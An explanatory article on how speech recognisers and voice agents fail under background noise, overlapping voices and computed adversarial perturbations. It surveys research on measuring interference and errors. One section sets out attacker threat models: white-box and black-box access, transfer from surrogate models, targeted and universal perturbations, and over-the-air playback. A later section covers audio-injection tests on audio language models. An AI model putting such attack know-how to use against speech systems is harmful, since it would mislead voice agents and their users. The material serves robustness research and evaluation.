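# Adversarial Noise and Overlapping Speech Against Speech Recognition

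## How speech recognition works and what interferes with it

Speech recognition is the automatic conversion of recorded speech into text. Dictation software, live captions, voice assistants and automated telephone agents depend on it. A microphone picks up every sound that reaches it, so a recording of a spoken request often includes other sounds, such as a fan, a slammed door, a television or a second person talking. Any of these can change the resulting text. Computed noise, which researchers also call an adversarial perturbation, can change it too. It is a small signal that somebody has optimised to make a particular model transcribe wrongly.

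### From waveform to text

Suppose someone says "turn off the light", which takes about two seconds. A microphone converts the changing air pressure into a waveform, which a computer stores as a list of numbers. Whisper, an open model that OpenAI released in 2022, uses 16,000 numbers per second of audio, so the sentence becomes a list of about 32,000.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps Whisper takes next. Software cuts the waveform into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy in each window across 80 frequency bands. The result is a short-time spectrum, a grid with 80 rows for frequency and, for two seconds of audio, about 200 columns for time. A vowel appears as a few horizontal stripes and a "t" as a short vertical burst.

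Interference is already in the grid by this point. Sounds add up in the air, so the recording is the sum of the wanted speech and everything else:

$$x(t) = s(t) + n(t)$$

Nothing in the recording marks which part of $x$ came from the speaker.

A neural network called the encoder then turns the grid into a sequence of vectors, each describing the sound around one moment. Whisper's encoder halves the time resolution to one vector every 20 milliseconds, or about 100 for this sentence. Its attention layers link each moment to all the others, so a bang during one word can also alter the vectors for the neighbouring words.

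The remaining step is to convert about 100 vectors into 18 characters, counting the spaces, with nothing to indicate which vector belongs to which letter. Developers have three main ways of doing this, which tend to fail differently when the sound is poor.

### Three families of decoder

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) assigns a label to every frame. The label is either a character or a "blank" that stands for no new character. Li (2021), in *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, gives the word "team" as an example: one valid path through eight frames is blank, blank, t, blank, e, a, m, m. Merging the repeated letters and deleting the blanks leaves the word. (A real double letter, as in "off", needs a blank between its two halves.) Many paths lead to the same text, so the model adds up their probabilities:

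$$P(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{\mathbf{q}\in B^{-1}(\mathbf{y})}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(q_t\mid\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the audio, $\mathbf{y}$ the text and $B^{-1}(\mathbf{y})$ the set of paths that collapse to that text. The product assumes that, given the audio, the label at one frame does not depend on the labels at the others, which critics of CTC often attack. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, point out that such a model does not learn which letters usually follow which, so developers often add a separate language model. Without one, a CTC model would probably turn a half-covered word into a misspelling or a gap. This is only a rough expectation because, as Li notes, an encoder with attention implicitly learns something about language.

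A transducer, or RNN-T, adds a second network that takes the labels written so far as its input. A third network combines its output with the encoder's. At each step the model either emits a character and stays at the same frame, or emits a blank and moves to the next one. The probability of the next label is

$$P(y_u\mid\mathbf{x}_{1:t},\ \mathbf{y}_{1:u-1})$$

which depends on the earlier text and on the audio up to the present moment $t$, but on nothing later. That makes the transducer a natural fit for live use, and Li described it in 2021 as the industry's dominant choice for streaming. It has a habit of its own: unless training discourages it, the model delays a label until more audio has come in.

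Encoder-decoder models, Whisper among them, write the text piece by piece. Each new piece depends on all the audio and on all the text before it:

$$P(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{u} P(y_u\mid\mathbf{x},\ \mathbf{y}_{1:u-1})$$

In its basic form, this design needs the complete utterance before it can start. Radford and colleagues call Whisper's decoder "an audio-conditional language model", meaning that it predicts text from the preceding words as well as the audio. If a noise half covers "light", the words "turn off the" still make "light" far more probable than "like". But the decoder also favours likely text when the audio doesn't support it. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) attributes Whisper's invented sentences to the decoder relying on its learned expectations when acoustic evidence is weak or absent, which produces fluent text that nobody spoke. OpenAI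 trained Whisper to emit a special marker for segments without speech, but the problem persists.

For a user, the kind of error can matter more than the number of errors. Users are more likely to check a garbled word than a smooth sentence that nobody said. If a clatter covers "off" in "turn off the light" and the transcript reads "turn on the light", the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) is one in four, but the request now means the opposite.

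Li reports that developers routinely combine model families by training encoder-decoder models with a CTC output on the same encoder. A difference between two products therefore may not come from the decoder alone.

### Voice agents and voice activity detection

Many recognisers now work inside voice agents, which answer the speaker and may act on the request. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) describes a cascade in which one model transcribes the caller's speech, a language model selects a reply or action, and a third model converts the reply to speech. Speech-to-speech models, such as OpenAI's Realtime service and Google's Gemini Live, take in audio and answer in audio without a separate transcription step. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) describes a hybrid in which OpenAI's GPT-Live handles the conversation as audio but passes tool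 calls to a text-based language model.

The choice between a cascade and a speech-to-speech model affects what interference can damage and how easily anyone can find the damage. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Voice Agents* that a cascade's intermediate text makes errors easier to locate. But one stage passes its errors to the next, and the transcript drops intonation and overlap, which might have shown that two people were talking. A speech-to-speech model can keep those cues, but its internal decisions are harder to inspect.

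A speech model can keep a cue without using it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech models with cascades built on the same language model. It found Ultravox almost indistinguishable from its cascade, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its own, and the cascades did better in background noise. Qwen2-Audio dates from 2024, so the noise result does not settle how current speech-to-speech models compare.

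A speech recogniser usually receives its audio through a voice activity detector, a small program that classifies each short frame as speech or not speech. According to *Window Size Matters* (Kumar, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the detector affects when audio goes to the recogniser, when an utterance counts as finished, and how much computing is used on silence. Missing a frame of speech can clip a word, and mistaking other sound for speech can end the turn too early or too late. Even an excellent recogniser can therefore receive the wrong section of audio.

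The speech detector TEN VAD failed in loud babble, the murmur of many voices, in tests by Kumar and colleagues, who work at a company that uses it. They measured the probability that it rates a random speech frame above a random non-speech frame, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. TEN VAD scored 0.917 over nine types of noise together. In babble, it scored 0.916 at a signal-to-noise ratio (the power of the wanted speech relative to the interference) of 20 decibels, but only 0.509 at −5 decibels. Kumar and colleagues did not break down the results for its two rivals by noise type, so the figures do not show that TEN VAD is worse than they are.

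Babble is hard to handle because it is speech, and standard detectors count any human voice as a positive. *Foreground Voice Activity Detection* (Yang, Huzaifah and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible consequences in a voice agent. The recogniser may transcribe a bystander's words, which the language model then answers. Constant background talk may keep the detector from signalling the end of the user's turn, so the agent stays silent. A bystander may also trigger a barge-in, the mechanism by which a user interrupts the agent, and the agent stops mid-sentence. Yang and colleagues work for a company and propose their own detector, but measurements on real call recordings in *The Voice on the Line* (2026) support their basic complaint. On one set of recordings, an agent's detector registered a new start of speech 5.09 times a minute in stretches where only someone other than the caller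 was talking. A noise-suppression filter raised the count to 6.54, since a background voice resembles a caller more closely once the noise around it is removed.

### Five kinds of interference

Five kinds of unwanted sound can interfere with the same request in the same kitchen. A distractor is a competing sound or voice that the system should ignore.

| Kind | Example while someone says "turn off the light" | What it adds to the recording |
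|---|---|---|
| Steady ambient noise | An extractor fan hums | Energy at much the same frequencies throughout |
| Sudden sound | A pan lid hits the floor during "off" | A short, strong burst, with the other words left clear |
| Extraneous voice | A radio presenter reads the football results | Real words with no bearing on the request |
| Voice close in meaning | Someone at the table says "leave the light on" | Real words that would make sense as the request |
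| Computed noise | A loudspeaker plays a faint hiss optimised against one recognition model | Small changes chosen for their effect on that model's output |

The boundaries between these kinds of interference are loose. As more people join a crowd, their separate voices merge into something like steady noise, and computed noise need not sound like hiss. Distinguishing a radio from a person at the table is useful mainly for cascades, where a language model processes the transcript. The model may discard a football score from the radio as irrelevant to a request, but it is much less likely to discard "leave the light on" from someone at the table.

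### Energetic and informational masking

Hearing science distinguishes two ways that one sound can interfere with another. Energetic masking occurs when the interference covers the wanted speech because it has energy at the same times and frequencies, as the noise of an extractor fan does. Informational masking occurs when the interference confuses the listener because it is intelligible or similar to the wanted speech, even where the wanted speech remains audible.

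*Determining the energetic and informational components of speech-on-speech masking* (Kidd, Mason and colleagues, 2016) separated the two components in six young adults with normal hearing. Through headphones, each listener followed a woman whose sentence began with the name "Sue" while two other women spoke similar sentences from the same apparent position. The experimenters measured how loud her voice had to be, relative to each competing voice, for listeners to get half the words right. When the competing speech was intelligible, her voice had to be about as loud as each competitor (−0.4 decibels). Reversing each competing word in time made it unintelligible, and her voice could then be far quieter (−17.1 decibels). With competing male voices, the level was −21.8 decibels.

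To test whether the altered voices simply covered less of the target, the team divided each mixture into small tiles of time and frequency and deleted every tile in which the competitors had more energy than the target. Listeners then needed nearly the same level, between −28.7 and −30.6 decibels, whichever competitors had been present. The amount of covering had hardly differed, so most of the original gap came from informational masking. When the competing voices were intelligible, listeners disproportionately misreported words that a competitor had said, which fits this account. Reversing the competing voices helped by 16.7 decibels with two competitors but only 7.8 with four, because four voices leave fewer gaps.

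The division is a simplification even for people. Reversing speech changes its loudness pattern as well as its meaning. *Noises on*, a 2024 review of how the brain deals with noise, points out that natural speech starts abruptly and fades slowly, while reversed speech gets louder slowly and stops abruptly, and that nerve cells respond differently to the two patterns.

Bleeck (2026), in *In Silico Modeling of the RAMPHO Buffer*, explores whether machines show anything similar, using a small simulation with wav2vec 2.0, a CTC recogniser from 2020. He measured the model's uncertainty about each speech sound as entropy, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one answer. At 20 decibels, entropy was about 0.16 with a competing voice and 0.11 with steady noise. Scrambling the voice to make its words unintelligible lowered entropy to the steady-noise level. At 0 decibels, however,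 entropy was higher with the scrambled voice (0.85) than with the intelligible one (0.67), because scrambling had filled in the brief dips in the natural voice that let the target through, an effect known as glimpsing. The simulation used only one narrative and one old model, and entropy is not a count of wrong words. The results make it plausible that the two kinds of masking have separate effects on a recogniser, but they don't show how much text is lost to either one.

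No entropy measure captures whether a listener knows which speaker to follow. Kidd's listeners knew because the target always began with "Sue", but an ordinary recogniser has no such instruction. If it transcribes both the request and the remark from the table, it fails the user even though the transcript is accurate.

### What an attacker knows, wants and can reach

Attacks that use computed noise differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how a tiny change to each number in the waveform would raise or lower the probability of a given transcript. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the weights and can at most submit audio and look at the result. A black-box attacker can compute noise against a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and hope that the noise also works on the real target. Noise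 that works on a model it was not computed for is said to transfer.

White-box access is possible outside the laboratory for some products. Whisper's weights are public, so anyone can inspect the recogniser inside a service that runs it unmodified. Zolkepli puts downloads of Whisper large-v3 at roughly 4.6 million a month. For a closed commercial model, white-box results matter only to the extent that the attacks transfer to it.

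An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong transcript, while a targeted attack must produce a specific transcript that the attacker has chosen. Untargeted attacks are generally easier because almost any change to the transcript is enough.

An attacker who can edit the audio file can add the noise exactly, sample by sample. In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the noise and a microphone records it, so the loudspeaker, the room's echoes and the distance all alter it. When the target is live speech, the attacker also does not know what the speaker will say next, and so usually uses a universal perturbation, a single signal meant to work on many utterances.

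Deliberate interference is the same kind of sound as accidental noise. A radio left on by accident and the same radio switched on to disrupt a call produce the same waveform, and the recogniser's output will be equally bad. Intent changes only how the sound is chosen. An attacker can try many sounds and keep the one that causes the most errors, so a system's average performance in everyday noise is a poor guide to its performance under attack.

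Researchers study these problems by mixing noise or voices into recorded sentences at fixed levels, and by running simulated calls against complete agents. They usually develop adversarial noise on a model they can inspect, then test it on other models, through loudspeakers and against defences. Mixing recordings gives exact control over the interference, while simulated calls and tests in real rooms are closer to ordinary use.

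## How interference and errors are measured

Researchers mostly use the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) to measure how strong an interfering sound is, and the word error rate (WER) to measure how much it damages the transcript. These measures let them compare sounds such as an extractor fan and a hiss computed to cause errors in Whisper. Both depend on choices that papers often report only in an appendix.

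### Signal-to-noise ratio

The usual measure of a recording's strength is its root mean square (RMS): square every sample, take the average, then take the square root. The SNR compares the RMS of the speech $s$ with that of the noise $n$, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{RMS}(s)}{\mathrm{RMS}(n)}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, the speech and the noise are equally strong. At 20 decibels the speech has ten times the RMS amplitude of the noise, and at −20 decibels it has a tenth. Doubling the speech's RMS amplitude relative to the noise adds about 6 decibels.

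To mix a noise file into speech at a chosen SNR, software multiplies every noise sample by the same gain:

$$g = \frac{\mathrm{RMS}(s)}{\mathrm{RMS}(n)}\cdot 10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}$$

Suppose the speech has an RMS of 0.05 (on the common scale where samples run from −1 to 1), the fan recording has an RMS of 0.2, and the researcher wants a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels. The fan recording then needs a gain of 0.079, which lowers its RMS to 0.016. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) prepared noisy test recordings this way in *Speech Robust Bench*, repeating or trimming noise clips to match the length of the speech. Their main text lists environmental noise at 10 to 40 decibels, but their table of settings lists 0 to 30.

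The formula averages over the whole file, including pauses. If the user speaks for only five seconds of a ten-second recording, the RMS of the file is 3 decibels lower than the RMS of the speech. Noise mixed in at an SNR of 10 decibels is then 3 decibels quieter than it would be if the researcher had measured only the speech. The formula also ignores frequency. A low rumble and a babble of voices can have the same SNR, but the rumble leaves most speech frequencies uncovered.

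### Why averages mislead for sudden sounds

Take a ten-second utterance with an RMS of 0.05 and drop a pan lid on the floor. The bang lasts 0.1 seconds and has an RMS of 0.5. Averaged over the file, its RMS is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.5^2}{10}} = 0.05$$

which is the same as the speech, so the SNR is 0 decibels. That figure normally describes a recording with noise as strong as the voice throughout. Here the SNR is −20 decibels during the bang, and the other 9.9 seconds are clean.

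Segmental SNR is meant to do better. Software cuts the recording into short frames, calculates an SNR for each and averages the results. *Dompteur* (2021), a study of a defence against computed noise, used segmental SNR to prepare sounds for a listening test. For the pan lid, this measure fails in the other direction. With frames of 0.1 seconds, 99 of the 100 contain no noise, so their SNR is infinite and has to be capped. With a cap of 35 decibels, the average is 34.5, which suggests an almost clean recording. A sudden sound is better described by its local SNR, how long it lasts and which word it hits.

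### Norms and peaks

Papers on computed noise often limit the noise with a norm, a single number for the size of a whole list of samples. The maximum-sample norm, written $L_\infty$, is the largest change to any one sample. The Euclidean norm, $L_2$, is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i|\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} = \sqrt{N}\cdot\mathrm{RMS}(\delta)$$

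The $L_2$ norm is the RMS multiplied by $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of samples, so the ratio of two $L_2$ norms gives the ordinary SNR when both signals have the same length. The maximum-sample norm doesn't determine the SNR, because it limits the size of each sample but doesn't indicate how many samples reach that limit.

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, introduced a decibel measure based on peaks, which many later papers copied:

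$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}$$

Here $x$ is the original speech and $\delta$ is the added noise. The sign is the opposite of SNR's, so a lower number means quieter noise.

Suppose the speech has an RMS of 0.05 and a peak of 0.5, and the perturbation has an RMS of 0.005 and a peak of 0.01. The SNR is $20\log_{10}(0.05/0.005)$, or 20 decibels. The peak measure is $20\log_{10}(0.01/0.5)$, or about −34 decibels. Anyone who drops the minus sign and reads 34 decibels as an SNR will underestimate the noise's RMS by a factor of five. The two measures differ in magnitude because the speech has a few tall peaks, ten times its RMS, while the noise stays close to its limit, with a peak only twice its RMS.

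The noise in Carlini and Wagner's first experiment averaged −31 decibels on this measure. They described such noise as nearly inaudible, though they granted that the measure might be imperfect. *WaveGuard* (2021) limited the noise to 500 in 16-bit samples, which range from about −32,768 to 32,767, and described noise at that limit as fairly perceptible. For speech that peaks at half the maximum sample value, that limit is −30 decibels. The two teams therefore described noise at almost the same level in nearly opposite ways, and we can't tell from the decibel level alone which description is right.

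### One sound, five decibel figures

Researchers calculate SNR in different ways. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) requires an SNR of at least 27 decibels, but enforces it by comparing the largest noise sample with the RMS of the speech. For the speech above, no sample may change by more than 0.0022, a stricter limit than an ordinary SNR of 27 decibels. Shah and colleagues use $L_2$ norms to compute noise for a single utterance. For a universal perturbation, they use maximum-sample norms in the same formula, then rescale the result to an ordinary SNR for testing.

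Studies can also measure the added noise against different reference signals. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann, 2025) attacks software that cleans up noisy speech, so the input is already a mixture of speech and background noise. The paper measures the added noise against that mixture, which is stronger than the speech alone.

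Applied to the perturbation from the worked example, these formulas give five different answers:

| What the formula compares | Where it appears | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RMS of speech to RMS of noise | Shah and colleagues, noise for one utterance | 20 dB |
| Peak of noise to peak of speech | Carlini and Wagner | −34 dB |
| Peak of speech to peak of noise | Shah and colleagues, while computing universal noise | 34 dB |
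| RMS of speech to peak of noise | Nafez and colleagues | 14 dB |
| RMS of noisy mixture to RMS of added noise | Makarov and colleagues | 23 dB, if the existing background is as strong as the speech |

Papers do not all define SNR the same way. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) measures it between an attack sound and the everyday sound it imitates, and the noise setting in *VAmoS Bench* is not an instantaneous SNR. Equal figures in two papers therefore need not mean equally loud noise, and attacks can't be meaningfully ranked by reported SNR until the figures are converted to one formula.

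### Distance and echo

In a real room, the SNR depends on where people are. In a free field, such as outdoors or anywhere else without reflections, sound pressure halves each time the distance from the source doubles, a fall of about 6 decibels. If the user sits 1 metre from the microphone and an equally loud talker stands 4 metres away, the user's speech is $20\log_{10}(4/1)$, or about 12 decibels, stronger at the microphone.

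The advantage is smaller indoors because walls, floor and ceiling reflect sound, and the reflections add up to a background with roughly the same level throughout the room. In a room where direct sound and echo are equally strong at 1 metre from a talker, the microphone picks up 1 + 1 = 2 units of power from the user and 1/16 + 1 ≈ 1.06 from the other talker, which reduces the advantage from 12 decibels to 2.7. This figure is optimistic because it counts all of the user's echo as useful signal, although late echo overlaps the words that follow. Counting the user's echo as interference instead gives about −3 decibels. The calculation simplifies real rooms, and a directional microphone or a talker who faces away would also change the result.

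Acousticians describe echo by its RT60, the time a sound takes to fall by 60 decibels after its source stops. The simulated rooms in Shah and colleagues' benchmark average 0.27 seconds at the mildest setting and 1.33 seconds at the most severe. SNR does not account for echo. A sound-level meter also reads in decibels, but it measures sound against a fixed air pressure, so finding the SNR in a "60-decibel room" also requires knowing how loudly the user spoke.

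### Whether anyone would notice

Attackers who want their noise to pass unnoticed often report a perceptual score, which is a program's estimate of how people would rate a recording's quality. One such score, PESQ, is calculated by comparing the altered recording with the original. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) gives the PESQ scale as −0.5 to 4.5. PESQ was long the standard for telephone lines, but the newer POLQA has replaced it.

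STOI also needs the original, but it estimates how intelligible the speech is. *Too Good to Be True* (De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) describes the calculation for its extended version, ESTOI. Software tracks how the level in each frequency band rises and falls over time, then measures how closely the two recordings agree. DNSMOS is a neural network that needs no original. Reddy, Gopal and Cutler (2021), in *DNSMOS P.835*, trained it on human ratings to score the speech, the background and the whole separately. Its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.94 for speech and 0.98 for the other two.

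None of these measures estimates whether a listener would notice an added sound. Anyone can hear a faint hiss in the pauses, but it can barely lower STOI if every word stays intelligible. DNSMOS does not compare a recording with the original, so it cannot detect that a sound was added. It is also a neural network, and *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) reports that computed noise shifted the scores of a quality predictor of this kind.

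The scores can improve even when both people and speech recognizers get more words wrong. De Oliveira and colleagues ran recordings with SNRs between −2.5 and 10 decibels through several noise-removal programs and asked 20 people to write down what they heard. With one of those programs, SE-Mamba, POLQA rose from 1.86 to 2.79 and ESTOI from 56% to 72%, but the listeners' word accuracy fell from 85.6% to 77.7% and Whisper Large v3 Turbo's fell from 94.1% to 86.7%.

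Some attackers use a model of hearing directly. For each small tile of time and frequency, Makarov and colleagues calculate the level below which the existing sound should hide the noise through the energetic masking described earlier. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) also applied a masking threshold, but 83% of evaluators still heard noise in the examples it had labelled imperceptible and designed to withstand room acoustics, compared with only 6% for the clean audio.

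A listening test needs unaltered recordings for comparison. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), listeners rated unaltered recordings as clean only 82% of the time, so a rate below 100% doesn't by itself prove that people heard the attack. They rated recordings with noise shaped by a hearing model as clean 36% of the time, which leaves little doubt that they heard the noise. These attacks are old, and the percentages may not hold for newer ones, but listening tests are still needed.

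### Word and character error rate

WER starts from an edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turn the correct text into the transcript. A change is a substitution ($S$), a deletion ($D$) or an insertion ($I$), and $N$ is the number of words spoken:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation on characters, which suits languages such as Mandarin that do not put spaces between words. Here are four possible transcripts of "turn off the kitchen lights", with spaces counted as characters:

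| Transcript | Errors in words | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn off the kitchen light | 1 substitution | 20% | 4% |
| turn on the kitchen lights | 1 substitution | 20% | 7% |
| (nothing) | 5 deletions | 100% | 100% |
| turn off the kitchen lights the match ended in a draw | 6 insertions | 120% | 96% |

The second transcript reverses the request, as "turn on the light" did earlier, but it has the same WER as the harmless first one. The last transcript contains the whole request but has the worst WER of the four because it also includes words from a radio. Whether it causes trouble depends on how the next program handles the extra words about football.

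The word error rate (WER) has no upper limit, because a recogniser can insert any number of words. De Oliveira and colleagues saw Whisper repeat itself until the WER of one recording reached 2,161%. A few such cases can greatly raise an average. For one small Whisper model, the correlation between its accuracy and that of human listeners on individual recordings was 0.82 when the researchers capped the WER at 100%, and 0.32 when they did not.

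The method of averaging matters for the same reason. Suppose a recogniser adds four words to the one-word reply "stop" and makes one mistake in a 99-word message. Pooling the errors gives 5 in 100, or 5%. Averaging the two rates, 400% and about 1%, gives about 200%. Shah and colleagues pool the errors, as is common.

Before counting errors, researchers usually strip punctuation and capital letters, and the details of this clean-up can affect the score more than moderate noise does. In de Oliveira and colleagues' tests, leaving punctuation in lowered the accuracy of two CTC models by about 10 points, because those models do not output any. Hyphens can have a larger effect. *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors* (2026) gives the example of "she worked on state-of-the-art systems", transcribed without the hyphens. This counts as one substitution and three insertions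 in a five-word sentence, a WER of 80%, even though every word is correct.

When two people talk, the evaluator also has to decide whose words belong in the reference text. The last transcript in the table would have a WER of zero if its reference included the radio. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) surveys the WER variants used for meetings and concludes that no single one is ideal. For a voice agent, the reference has to contain only the user's words.

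### Degradation and meaning

A recogniser with a WER of 30% in noise may be accurate on clean audio, or it may already have a WER of 28% there. Shah and colleagues therefore report degradation, the WER with interference minus the WER on clean audio. For everyday noise, they also divide degradation by an estimate, based on PESQ and DNSMOS, of how much the noise lowered speech quality. They do not do this for computed noise, because it differs from model to model. Their figures for the two kinds of interference are therefore on different scales.

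Subtracting the WER in quiet from the WER in noise measures the effect of noise only if the sentences are the same in both conditions. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested eleven dictation systems on one person's speech. OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had a WER of 7.3% in a quiet room and 3.6% with a fan running. The speaker read different messages in the two conditions, so the drop can't be attributed to the fan, and Mansoor and colleagues warn against treating the fan recordings as a test of noise.

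Their results also show how much a single error rate can hide. Zoom's system and GPT-Live-Transcribe both scored 7.4% on quiet speech, but on whispered messages Zoom's error rate was 34.7%, compared with 8.8% for GPT-Live-Transcribe, mostly because Zoom's system left out 28% of the words. Omissions on that scale need a different remedy from scattered misheard words, so it helps to report substitutions, deletions and insertions separately.

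Several measures are meant to capture meaning. *WER is Unaware* (2025) lists among its alternatives versions of WER that give important words more weight. Other measures compare numerical representations of what the two texts mean. These can overlook a missing hyphen, but they may well rate "turn on the kitchen lights" and "turn off the kitchen lights" as similar, because the two commands share a topic and nearly all their words.

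A narrower test can be more useful. *Beyond WER* (2026), a study of software that writes up medical consultations, reports a negation error rate, which is the percentage of conversations in which at least one clinically relevant item is reversed, such as "no fever" becoming "fever". This measure would catch the equivalent of "on" for "off", but it detects only the kind of mistake it was designed to find, and it counts a conversation with ten reversed items the same as a conversation with one.

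## Controlled tests with ambient noise and sudden sounds

When researchers mix recorded noise into clean speech at fixed signal-to-noise ratios, the speaker, words and microphone stay the same across conditions. Any change in the output therefore comes from the noise, whereas in Mansoor and colleagues' fan recordings it might have had another cause.

Researchers then score either the transcript or, for systems that answer questions, the answers. The two scores can differ considerably, because a system can mishear several words and still answer correctly.

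### Babble at fixed levels

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* used this design to compare speech models with cascades in babble. Its author, Jayadev Billa, had synthetic voices read short texts aloud. The systems had to name the topic of a news item, judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, or answer a multiple-choice question about everyday knowledge. For two of the voices, he mixed in babble at 15, 10, 5 and 0 decibels. At 0 decibels, two systems changed places on the sentiment task:

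| System | Clean | Babble at 0 dB | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.4% | 80.2% | −10.2 |
| Whisper large-v3 with the language model Qwen2.5-7B | 88.4% | 85.8% | −2.6 |

Gemini performed better than the cascade in quiet but worse in noise. At 0 decibels, the four speech models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on the sentiment and everyday-knowledge tasks, while the cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points across the tasks.

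Billa attributes the cascade's loss of only 2.6 points to Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied audio. His results on clean audio suggest another reason, which is that sentiment can be classified from a fairly poor transcript. Replacing Whisper large-v3 with the much smaller Whisper small lowered the cascade's sentiment score only from 88.5% to 87.8%. The cascade could therefore have misheard many words and still lost only 2.6 points, and it might do much worse at transcribing a phone number.

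Gemini and the cascade also use different language models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of taking in audio directly. Gemini 2.0 Flash is now an old model.

Newer speech models still lose accuracy in noise. *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of natural, mechanical and human noise as a baseline for its own attack. These recordings lowered all six models' accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points on questions about speech, music and other sounds. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 73.7% to 58.7%. Its accuracy at naming the emotion in a voice fell from 40.0% to 13.3%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight emotions.

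These losses can't be compared with Billa's, because Zhang and colleagues used different tasks and matched the strength of the noise to their attack where they could. They also didn't test any cascades. Whether the newest speech models now match cascades in babble is still unknown.

### People and machines in the same noise

Mixed recordings also allow a comparison with people, who can listen to exactly the same files. In de Oliveira and colleagues' listening test, Whisper large-v3 turbo got more words right in noise than the human listeners did. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* reports a less flattering comparison for Arabic speech, at 10, 5, −5 and −10 decibels. It covers Whisper, a transcription service called TurboScribe and three groups of listeners. The average error rates were:

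| | Words left out | Words replaced | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind listeners | 11% | 7% | 3% |
| Sighted listeners | 19% | 12% | 6% |
| Hearing-impaired listeners | 38% | 25% | 21% |
| Whisper | 7% | 18% | 19% |
| TurboScribe | 8% | 16% | 17% |

Whisper left out fewer words than any group of people, but it added about three times as many words as the sighted listeners. People who miss a word often leave a gap, while Whisper tends to write something, as one would expect from a decoder that favours likely text.

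I trust the pattern of errors here more than their size. The same study reports that the blind listeners were 85% accurate at −10 decibels, their worst condition, so their average error should be below 15%. But the words they left out or replaced already come to 18%. The two studies also used different listeners, recordings and noise levels, with the Arabic test going 7.5 decibels lower than de Oliveira and colleagues' test. Together they don't settle whether Whisper or a person recognizes speech better in noise.

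### Sounds that change the answer without covering the words

Noise can also affect a system's output without obscuring any words. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2025) tested five models that take in audio and text together. Each model received a synthetic conversation and a written question about it, such as where it was taking place. The researchers then added a natural sound, apparently before or after the conversation. In one example, two people discuss the time and a meeting, and adding a toilet flush changed the answer from "office" to "bathroom". In another, the sound of sea waves changed the answer from "street" to "seaside".

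Hou and colleagues counted how often the added sound failed to disrupt the answer. This happened in 64% of trials for Salmonn-7B, 32% for Qwen-omni-turbo, 26% for GPT-4o-audio-preview, 19% for Phi-4-multimodal and 10% for Qwen2-Audio. Their discussion describes Phi-4 as especially robust to this interference, which contradicts their own figure. A long instruction to ignore water, wind and other background sounds barely helped, changing the rates by between −2 and +5 points.

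A toilet flush is reasonable evidence that a conversation is happening in a bathroom, and a person might give the same answer, so these rates are less alarming than they look. The test shows that the models used a sound the experimenters wanted them to ignore, but the models may still have understood the conversation perfectly. It would be a more serious failure if the sound changed an answer it had no bearing on.

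Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, came closer to that case. They gave six open models written questions in arithmetic, science and general knowledge, which needed no audio. Alongside each question, the models received five seconds of silence, five seconds of faint synthetic noise, or a recording of a real sound. Besides accuracy, the team measured an influence rate, the share of the $N$ questions on which adding the audio turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right:

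$$\text{influence rate} = \frac{n_{\text{right}\to\text{wrong}} + n_{\text{wrong}\to\text{right}}}{N}$$

Qwen2.5-Omni-3B got 79.15% of the arithmetic questions right both with no audio and with silent audio. However, the influence rate, or the share of answers that changed, was 10.16%, with about 5% of answers going from right to wrong and as many from wrong to right. Phi-4-multimodal's accuracy on the science questions fell from 78.84% to 76.28% with silence and 74.40% with synthetic noise. Longer or louder audio made the effects worse, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones of the same design.

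Almost any change to a model's input can flip some answers, so these effects may not all be specific to audio. Li and colleagues also tried adding a written sentence that told the model to focus on useful information. With no audio, that sentence lowered Qwen's arithmetic score by 1.36 points, more than any of the sounds did, so for Qwen the audio looks like one more small disturbance. The effect on Phi-4 looks more specific to audio, because the sentence changed its clean scores by less than a point, while the sounds lowered its science score by between 2.6 and 4.4 points.

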